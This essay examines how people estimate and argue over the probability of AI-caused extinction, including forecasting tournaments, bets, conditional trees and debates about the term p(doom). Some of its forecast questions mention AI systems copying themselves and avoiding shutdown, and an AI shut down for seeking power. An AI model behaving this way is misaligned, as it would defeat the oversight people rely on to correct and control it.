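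Milder disasters distort prices too. An Australian commenter on *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* was tempted to bet on nuclear war but hesitated because most markets pay in US dollars. The commenter expected Australia to survive such a war better than most countries, so a payout would be more useful to them than to most traders, but a payout in US dollars might not be.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges, which would be valuable in a catastrophe that made ordinary winnings worthless. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* accepts that this could help with disasters that some people survive, but considers it a bigger obstacle that people are irrational about such risks and that a market can do little to correct them. Tickets would also be worthless against an AI that could get into the refuge.

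Another solution is to pay the pessimist first. Caplan (2017), an economist who finds the fear of AI fanciful, gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Each man gets his money while he can use it. But the bet is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and like any loan, it needn't be repaid if everyone is dead. Caplan later made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, in which $250 becomes $500 in under four years. At that rate, about 19% a year or more, Colbourn must either be very confident or care about more than the money.

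It is also hard to infer anyone's probability from such bets. Colbourn thinks AGI is at most five years away and has a 90% chance of bringing doom. He made a further bet, on the period to the end of 2027, with a donor who put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year (*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). If the pessimist must pay back double, then, ignoring interest, the bet shows only whether each person's probability is above or below 50%. Someone at 10% would have taken the donor's side as readily as someone at one in ten million. The optimists will also win any bet that is settled, because the debts can fall due only if doom has not happened.

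Isaac King, who wants people to stop talking about p(doom), set up a market that tries to avoid this problem. *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* resolves according to what experts in 2100 think people should have said in 2023 about the chance that AI would destroy humanity before 2075. A commenter objected that the hindsight bias would be enormous. Every expert polled would come from a world in which humanity had survived.

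### Predicting other people's predictions

In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Tetlock and two co-authors acknowledged that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback is slow and nearer events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find. They proposed also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, and the 2022 tournament did this for its long-run questions.

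The method is called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) recommend recruiting forecasters with good records, dividing them into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the *other* group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and honestly should then try to be accurate, because an accurate forecast should be close to that group's median.

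They illustrate the danger with three forecasters, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if all their answers match. Answering zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three say zero, or all three say 100 million, none of them gains by changing their answer alone, so both low-effort answers are stable. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and expects serious work to lead everyone to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

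Forecasters might still copy a bias they expect in others, ignore evidence they think the others lack, make little effort, or collude with a friend in the other group. Karger and colleagues propose a remedy for each. Large teams, for example, make private evidence rare. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In June 2021 they tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group was told that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. (A second measure, which used each person's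 whole range of forecasts, slightly favoured the people competing on accuracy.)

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but much weaker evidence that the method works for extinction. Someone predicting what superforecasters will say about oil prices should look at oil prices, but the best guide to what they will say about extinction is their previous estimate, which the tournament has now published.

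The scores can measure how well people understand the other camp, but not which camp is right. That understanding is worth measuring when two camps have argued for months without persuading each other. To score well, a forecaster who privately puts the risk at 50% but knows that the superforecasters will say about 0.4% should predict 0.4%. Everyone can get a perfect score even if both groups make the same mistake about the risk.

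The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting others' estimates tended to give lower estimates of the risk themselves. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates, so those who were unworried could have guessed well without any special insight. The finding therefore doesn't establish that better judges of the risk were less worried.

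### The questions that did resolve

The tournament also included questions whose answers could be checked within a few years. Its 59 questions had 172 parts, and by mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of them. These covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the superforecasters and the experts in each subject with educated members of the public and with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

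Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
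| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had thought each of the four results between two and four times as likely as the superforecasters had. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. The same rapid progress in language models drove all four, so the correct ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1.

The superforecasters were closer than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in all these cases, and on AI that made them less accurate.

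Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. The public did far worse, at about the level of the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat either algorithm, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Extinction questions have a more severe form of this problem, because "nothing will happen" is nearly always the winning answer to a question about a rare disaster. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend.

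The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether participants who were more accurate in the short run gave higher or lower estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The check used 38 questions, only some of them about AI, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship, but it found no sign of a strong one.

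The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress only partly discredit their low estimates of extinction. Even if they became certain that AGI or something like it would arrive by 2070, their estimate would rise only to the 1% they gave on that condition, a third of the AI experts' 3%. The remaining disagreement is about what happens after AGI, and an AI's score on a mathematics test has little bearing on that.

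More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

A year before these results, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't use such estimates at all. They start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the release of AI models because of a probability must therefore be able to justify that probability, and they see only three ways to do so.

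A forecaster can estimate risk from similar past cases, as car insurers do, but there are none for extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster can instead rely on a theory. This works for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones and calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for technology and politics. The remaining option is the forecaster's own judgment, backed by a good record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to an event so unlike any other.

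They also argue that a forecaster's record would never reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

This is less damning than it sounds. The number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck on ordinary events drowns out the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, the luck would cancel and only events with a probability below 1% would matter. On those, the second forecaster's expected score is worse by about 0.0000333 per question, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.000577. The number of such questions needed is roughly

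(1.645 × 0.000577 ÷ 0.0000333)² ≈ 800.

A tournament could feasibly include 800 questions about rare events, and so identify people who exaggerate rare risks in general. But it couldn't show that they also exaggerate the risk from AI, which may not resemble any of those events. This lack of similar cases is the strong part of the argument, and the trillion figure adds little.

Their claim that scoring encourages high estimates has a similar weakness. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it seems prudent to err upwards. That may inflate estimates of disasters that people survive. But nobody would be left to impose the penalty after extinction, so forecasters have an incentive to give extinction a low probability. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they say that worried people are more likely to take up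 AI safety or forecasting.

They added that anyone who trusted the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. The 2025 results don't support this, since the groups tied overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

### An unknowable risk and a low one

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had many good parts, but complained that it implicitly treats "p(doom) is unknowable" as evidence that p(doom) is very low. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Byrnes asked why they didn't also require policies to help if it is high. He also objected that they discuss what might bias estimates upwards but not downwards, and that they dismiss the possibility of settling anything by arguing about AI itself.

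The blogger Scott Alexander had made the central point a year earlier in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, people would not be reassured that nobody could say what would happen. Appeals to history don't help, because the estimate depends on which history people choose. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

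Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments supports Byrnes, since even a little doubt about a very low estimate can raise it many times over. But doubt about a very high estimate lowers it, so Byrnes's reply doesn't support 90%. It doesn't support 50% either. Alexander recommends that figure for a statement about which one knows nothing, but people know something about AI, and "doom or no doom" is only one of many ways to divide up the future.

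Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this in a footnote. They consider reasons for underestimation out of scope because the people who want to restrict others' freedom rely on high estimates and so have to defend them. That is a reasonable rule about who must justify a restriction, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. They also go beyond this rule by claiming that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is a forecast about an unprecedented event, and they give no reference class, theory or track record for it. Byrnes's version of their test seems fairer, because under it a ban on advanced AI would do badly if the risk is negligible, and doing nothing would do badly if the risk is high.

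An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus responded to that forecast by asking by how much. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends numbers partly because they show how far someone's view has moved. In its main example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of arriving at one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated total. This is an embarrassing mistake in an essay defending probabilities, but it also supports the essay's case, since nobody could have caught it if the person had said "negligible" and "somewhat concerned".

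Byrnes's complaint about arguments over AI itself is the hardest to settle. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that another year without catastrophe fits a theory that makes doom likely about as well as one that makes it unlikely, so even a perfect reasoner would end the year with much the same disagreement. A commenter replied that beings who had never seen a meteor hit their planet could still work out what a moon-sized one would do, and that the world is full of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics. The author answered that everyone agrees on how meteors work, but people who disagree about doom disagree about the mechanism itself.

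The tournament partly supports the author. Its participants disagreed about near-term AI progress, and some proved more accurate than others, but their accuracy had no visible connection with how much they feared extinction. That may be because nobody chose those questions for their bearing on extinction. The essay recommends that rival camps agree in advance on which earlier events would change both their estimates, and in which direction.

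## Conditional trees: near-term questions that would change the estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this with two rival camps. In April and May 2023, it asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two other experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. The format, adversarial collaboration, requires opponents to describe each other's position fairly and to agree beforehand on what evidence should change their minds. Every two weeks, each participant spoke by video with someone from the other camp. The median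 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

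The institute counted only extinction, or a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a growing economy would not count.

The medians moved slightly closer, but little of the change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously since GPT-4 was released. Another had moved some probability to an AI takeover outside the definition, so that lower estimate offers little reassurance.

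Critics of the 2022 tournament had suspected that superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worrying. That is harder to believe here, because in a closing survey each camp listed the other's best arguments much as the other camp did. Still, some participants felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. Stubbornness isn't limited to debates about AI, either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of the scholars surveyed gave a clear yes when asked whether such projects had changed anyone's beliefs.

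### How little the near-term questions explained

Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their whole disagreement is then about whether the transformation will happen. Once they know, they will almost agree on the chance of extinction, at either 90% or less than 1%. The institute was looking for questions like this one.

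The institute found no near-term question whose answer would bring the camps much closer together. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute collected forecasts on the 33 most promising. The question that would narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by 5%.

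The median sceptic gave this event a 1% chance and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. This tenfold increase closes very little of the gap of more than 20 points with the concerned group. The median concerned participant gave the event a 25% chance, and their estimate would be 25% if it happened and about 23% if it didn't.

Arithmetic explains some of this, because a person who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever putting it above 1%. The institute also asked about each event separately, so several surprises together might explain more than 5% of the gap. But some of the most debated topics had no effect on the median participant in either camp, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles by itself, and whether the government would require testing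 before AI systems are deployed.

Each camp would change its estimate most if its own authorities changed their minds. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Shah, would say by 2030 that their estimates had halved. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if this happened and raise it to about 32% if it didn't. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate in either case, but would raise it to 1% if the superforecasters' median reached 5%.

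It can be sensible to follow people one trusts, since they may have learned something by 2030. But Christiano and Soares would still need their own reasons to halve their estimates. If they are also following their colleagues, a whole camp could keep its estimates unchanged because nobody revises theirs first.

### What the two camps still disagreed about

The sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

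Many sceptics argued that killing every last person is very hard, so the institute also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median estimates were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned. These are closer than the two groups' estimates for extinction, but the groups evidently disagree about more than whether AI could kill everyone.

The camps nearly agreed on the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving 30% and the concerned 40%. People with such similar long-term views could give almost the same undated p(doom), yet differ by a factor of more than 160 about existential catastrophe by 2100. This gives some support to King's complaint about missing dates. But the thousand-year question also counted milder outcomes, such as a halving of the population or very low average well-being, so it is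 impossible to tell how much of the agreement comes from the extra time.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. No event before 2030 would show which starting point is right.

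### How to build a conditional tree

The institute was also working on a more systematic way to find such questions. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each fork is an event that either happens or doesn't, and the end of each branch shows the risk for someone who has followed that path. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how they built trees for extinction caused by AI:

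1. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of extinction by 2100.
2. The expert names an event that could happen by about 2030, has at least a 10% chance, and would change this probability substantially. The expert then gives a new probability, supposing the event has happened.
3. Still supposing this, the expert looks for a later event, perhaps by 2050, and then another by 2070.
4. Question writers turn each event into a question with exact criteria. "Major progress in interpretability", for example, needs a test of what counts as major.
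5. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how likely extinction would be if it happened.
6. The institute ranks the questions by how much the forecasters would learn from the answers.

Take an event C and a catastrophe U. A forecaster thinks that P(C) = 20%, that P(U | C) = 30%, and that P(U | not C) = 5%. The overall risk is therefore

P(U) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

Any three of these numbers determine the fourth, so the institute could ask for the overall risk, the chance of the event and the risk if it happened, then calculate the risk if it didn't. A forecaster who gives those answers commits to moving to 30% if the event happens and to 5% if the deadline passes without it. Somebody who gives only the overall 10% hasn't committed to changing it in either case.

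To rank the questions, the institute used value of information, the amount of uncertainty that an answer should remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability p is

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. The value of learning whether C happens is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

h(P(U)) − [P(C) × h(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × h(P(U | not C))].

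With natural logarithms, the example gives 0.325 − (0.2 × 0.611 + 0.8 × 0.199) = 0.044. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.325 of the uncertainty, so the question is worth about 14% of the maximum.

A question's value depends heavily on how likely the event is. If C had only a 1% chance of happening but would still move the forecaster's estimate to 30%, the question would be worth about 0.5% of the maximum. Many of the most frightening events rank low for this reason. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics would have raised their estimates more than tenfold after two separate incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. But they thought this so unlikely by 2030 that they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

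### The highest-ranked questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and produced 75 questions. They used one-minute guesses to choose a shortlist, which also included popular questions from forecasting sites. Eight superforecasters, whose average estimate for extinction was 0.25%, then considered the shortlist at length. So did 11 concerned experts, whose average was 17%, though each of them saw only some of the questions. The table gives each group's average score as a share of the maximum.

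| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
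| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think a pathogen that could cause extinction will be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

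The superforecasters found questions about concrete harms most informative, while the experts gave more weight to whether anyone had solved alignment. Only one score in the table is higher than the 14% in the invented example.

The averages are sensitive to individual answers. One superforecaster saw a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of ordinary life, but would have raised their p(doom) from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That person's answers gave the question a score of 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, which would have ranked the question much lower. The differences between questions were not statistically significant in either group.

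The last event in the table would move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. If nobody had built a capable and aligned system by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates by about half, presumably because they picture capable systems that nobody has aligned. The superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth, perhaps because they thought that if there was no aligned AGI, there was probably no AGI at all. Each group could then take the same outcome as support for what it already believed.

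Even so, the interviews seem to have produced better questions. For superforecasters, the interview questions with a 2030 deadline were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites with the same deadline, although the outlier accounts for part of this. Questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the sites, which choose questions for other reasons, such as public interest. Still, it suggests that someone who follows AI milestones closely may learn very little about the risk of extinction.

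The earliest deadline in the table is 2030. An event could settle some of the questions sooner, but several depend on the verdict of an expert panel, which somebody would have to convene. An event can also seem to settle a question without meeting its exact criteria. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both had already been released, so the question stayed open.

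### Whether forecasters would move as promised

Nobody can score P(U | C) directly. If C never happens, the estimate is never used, and if it does, the forecaster moves to 30%, which is another estimate of a catastrophe that nobody would survive to score. The institute can still check whether forecasters update their estimates as they said they would, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once answers to the near-term questions start to arrive in 2030.

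There is already some reason for doubt. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters took a further survey, which asked about all 16 combinations of four high-ranking events. On average, they put the chance of extinction at 0.94%, rising to about 10% if all four events happened and falling to about 0.3% if none did. But two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates since the previous July, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. That is a larger change than superforecasters expected, on average, from 13 of the 15 questions in the main ranking. The two may have been reacting to the news, or to the effort of thinking through so many scenarios.

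Forecasters also often gave inconsistent answers, in which the chance of the event multiplied by the risk if it happened exceeded their total risk. The institute caught such answers in its survey and asked people to revise them. The revised numbers are consistent, but people may not believe them any more than the first ones.

A forecaster may also have a good reason for not moving as promised. In 2019–20 British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over possible financial crime, in a country of about 67 million people. If AI fraud detectors did the same and the freezes lasted a year, that could be enough for the question about AI shutting people out of their money, since the threshold is 1% of the population. The superforecaster who had promised to go from 0.1% to 10% would presumably object that they had something else in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues see a similar difficulty in comparing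 the camps, because a concerned person may imagine an alarming version of an event while a sceptic imagines one that barely meets the criteria.

An event can also be a sign of danger without causing it. A strict new AI law might reduce the risk, but its passing might also mean something had frightened the legislators. Most participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have treated events as signs, so their answers can't show whether a law would help, even when they say they would be more worried after it passed.

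### A slow scenario with capable AI

The institute repeatedly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and has asked it about whole scenarios as well as single events. In an early survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the slow scenario described "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and household robots can load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help.

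The critic thought the lowest option should have been little or no progress. Without that option, people who expected AI to stagnate had to choose a scenario with a good deal of progress, and other respondents might take that scenario as the natural minimum. One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that "best matching" covered anything slower than the slow scenario, that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, and that other questions covered a wider range. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. That view has since become easier to hold, at least about programming. But the reply doesn't resolve the worry about anchoring, which only a second version of the question could test.

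A later and more damaging objection in the same post was that the institute had reported expected shares of the panel as probabilities. Respondents had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, but so might someone who sees a 30% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. The author at first defended the institute's reading, but by early December the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

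The wording also matters for the panel's 2026 forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert who gave those answers is committed to one of them only if people can agree in 2030 on which scenario has arrived. If half the panel says slow and half says rapid, the expert can choose either number. The 2% also covers everything from complete stagnation to AI that does a day's programming, although the risks in those two worlds may be very different.

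## Eliezer Yudkowsky's thread: the number as a sign of group identity

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to p(doom) is about what people use the number for, so clearer questions and better scenarios would not answer it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his thread on X in full. In it, he recalls spending two decades telling people around him to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" (guesses about when AGI will arrive) at parties. Just as they seemed to have listened, they began trading p(doom)s. He thinks people do both for the same psychological reasons.

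### The five objections

Two of Yudkowsky's objections are familiar. People with the same number may have wildly different models of the future, as David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer did when both arrived at 2% for Carlsmith's argument. The risk also depends on what people do about it, so Yudkowsky wants estimates that assume a particular course of action. (He would sooner ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction.)

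A third objection is that beliefs of this kind are really rough log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1 − p), so 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. They are useful for weighing evidence because a given piece of evidence shifts them by the same amount whatever the starting point. But a rough estimate in log-odds can translate into very different percentages. Someone who thinks the odds of disaster are "about even, give or take a factor of ten" could report anything from 9% to 91%. With the same vagueness around odds of 1,000 to 1 against, the range would be 0.01% to 1%. Yudkowsky says that forcing an intuition into a percentage may "do violence to your own mind", and he avoids doing so.

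Rohin Shah has described the same vagueness in his own estimate. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he asks readers not to take his 90% estimate that AI won't turn against humans too seriously. At another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. A range of 80–95% sounds fairly precise as a chance of safety, but it implies a p(doom) of 5–20%, which spans a factor of four.

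One commenter had often seen Yudkowsky take this position but had never seen him explain at length why numbers make thinking harder. The commenter thought that any such effect was smaller than the benefit of using numbers to check whether beliefs are consistent. Another reader defended Yudkowsky by comparing a p(doom) to an average. Suppose two people at a party each have a private list of numbers. They tell each other their averages, which are both seven, and conclude that they agree, though their lists may have no number in common. The exchange has misled them, because beforehand they knew that they knew nothing about each other's lists.

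Yudkowsky also complains that most people lack the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets needed to give a meaningful p(doom). People can train by putting probabilities on hundreds of questions and checking the answers, and may find that things they call 90% likely happen only 70% of the time. The graduates whose estimates went from 2% to 1 in 30 million are evidence for his complaint. But training doesn't seem to solve the problem for estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters have had plenty of practice, and their estimates in the 2022 tournament still differed by a factor of 100 billion.

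The fifth objection, from Yudkowsky, is that p(doom) has become "some sort of weird astrological sign". Everybody can have one, it takes a second to say, and people at parties ask for it to find out what type of person they have met. Yudkowsky thinks people should first consider the factual questions without pressure, such as how quickly AI will improve and how hard alignment is, and only then combine the answers into a guess. People who must first announce a number they will be judged by have a reason to answer the factual questions in whatever way supports it.

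### "Death with Dignity"

The LessWrong writer who reposted the thread had assumed for a while that Yudkowsky more or less invented p(doom), and suspected that other people thought so too. Orthonormal, a LessWrong user who replied to Yudkowsky on X, still held him partly responsible for it. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky had published "Death with Dignity", nominally an April Fools' post. In it he called humanity's survival very unlikely and urged people to work on improving the log-odds anyway. Orthonormal called p(doom) a predictable outgrowth of the discussion that followed, but an acceptable downside of making that discussion more serious. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about *changes* in the log-odds and that he had never tried to give an absolute number in it.

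Yudkowsky is right about the mathematics. Doubling the odds of survival adds the same amount to the log-odds whether they go from 1:1,000 to 1:500 or from 1:10 to 1:5, so people can work towards a doubling without agreeing on the starting odds. But readers who learn that survival is very unlikely will still ask for the probability.

The post can't have started the habit. Shah had used the term in a debate with Yudkowsky five months earlier, and a commenter remembers people in the San Francisco Bay Area "annoyingly and unproductively" asking about p(doom) before the post appeared. The writer who reposted the thread partly agrees with Orthonormal but mostly blames a culture of assigning probabilities to things. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, did much to create that culture.

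### A password for belonging

Isaac King makes a similar charge in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. He calls the term a shibboleth, a word that shows which group a speaker belongs to. In his account, people who worry about AI celebrate when somebody powerful uses it, and many of them treat a high number as a sign of membership. He recalls a post, which he couldn't find again, saying that too low a p(doom) could now get someone banned from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". Outsiders mock the term, and it makes it easier for them to see "doomers" as a single group and dismiss them all as soon as any member makes a bad argument.

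King also thinks the number is useless for persuasion. On Twitter he argued with effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They often called p(doom) a made-up number, and when people tried to explain probability theory to them, they often rejected the theory. He suspects that hearing two strange ideas together, extinction by AI and a percentage for something that has never happened, puts people off both. Campaigners got the world to take asteroids, nuclear war and climate change seriously without centring their arguments on specific probabilities. King would first get people used to such numbers on harmless topics, by saying things like "60% I'll go to the party tonight".

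The events of September 2026 are mixed evidence for this. Darren Jones cited Hubinger's 10% in his letter calling for a treaty, so the number didn't alienate everyone. But many people read Hubinger's reply as a blunder or as marketing, while Coxon's post reached a very large audience with the plain warning that AI could kill everyone.

A commenter told King that he was worrying about the wrong thing, because the *belief* that AI may well kill everyone is a thousand times stronger as a shibboleth than the term, and much easier to mock. King replied that people react to phrases more than to ideas. He said that Republicans will accept drug legalisation if someone describes it in right-wing language, and that a person who would be hated for praising eugenics can get a serious hearing for embryo selection. Someone else in the discussion rejected the label "effective altruist" because of the movement's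 association with atheism, but very much wanted to slow AI down. If King is right, dropping the term would help for a while, until the people who now use it as a badge found another, as they presumably would.

People also use the number to decide whom to ignore. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* calls this evaporative cooling. A liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape, and a group similarly becomes more uniform as its dissenters leave. Suppose five people put the risk at 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. Their average is 50%. If the two most worried stop listening to anyone below 50%, the average in their circle rises to 75%. If the two least worried stop listening to anyone above 50%, the average in theirs falls to 25%. Nobody has learned anything or changed their mind, but each pair is now the majority in its own circle.

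*Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that the main cause is fear rather than loyalty to a group, and that many people who talk about AI doom seem excited and transfixed by the horror, although there is a real concern behind it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread combined the two explanations, describing tribalism as one of the things that anxiety drives. All these writers, including Yudkowsky, are generalising from the people they know.

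### Counting the same evidence twice

Even people with no interest in belonging to a group may have good reasons to copy each other's numbers. An all-things-considered view takes other people's opinions into account, unlike an inside view such as Hinton's estimate of more than 50%. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* calls it reasonable to defer to people one respects, especially for someone who doesn't yet know much about AI. This becomes a problem when somebody collects the adjusted numbers and treats each one as a separate opinion.

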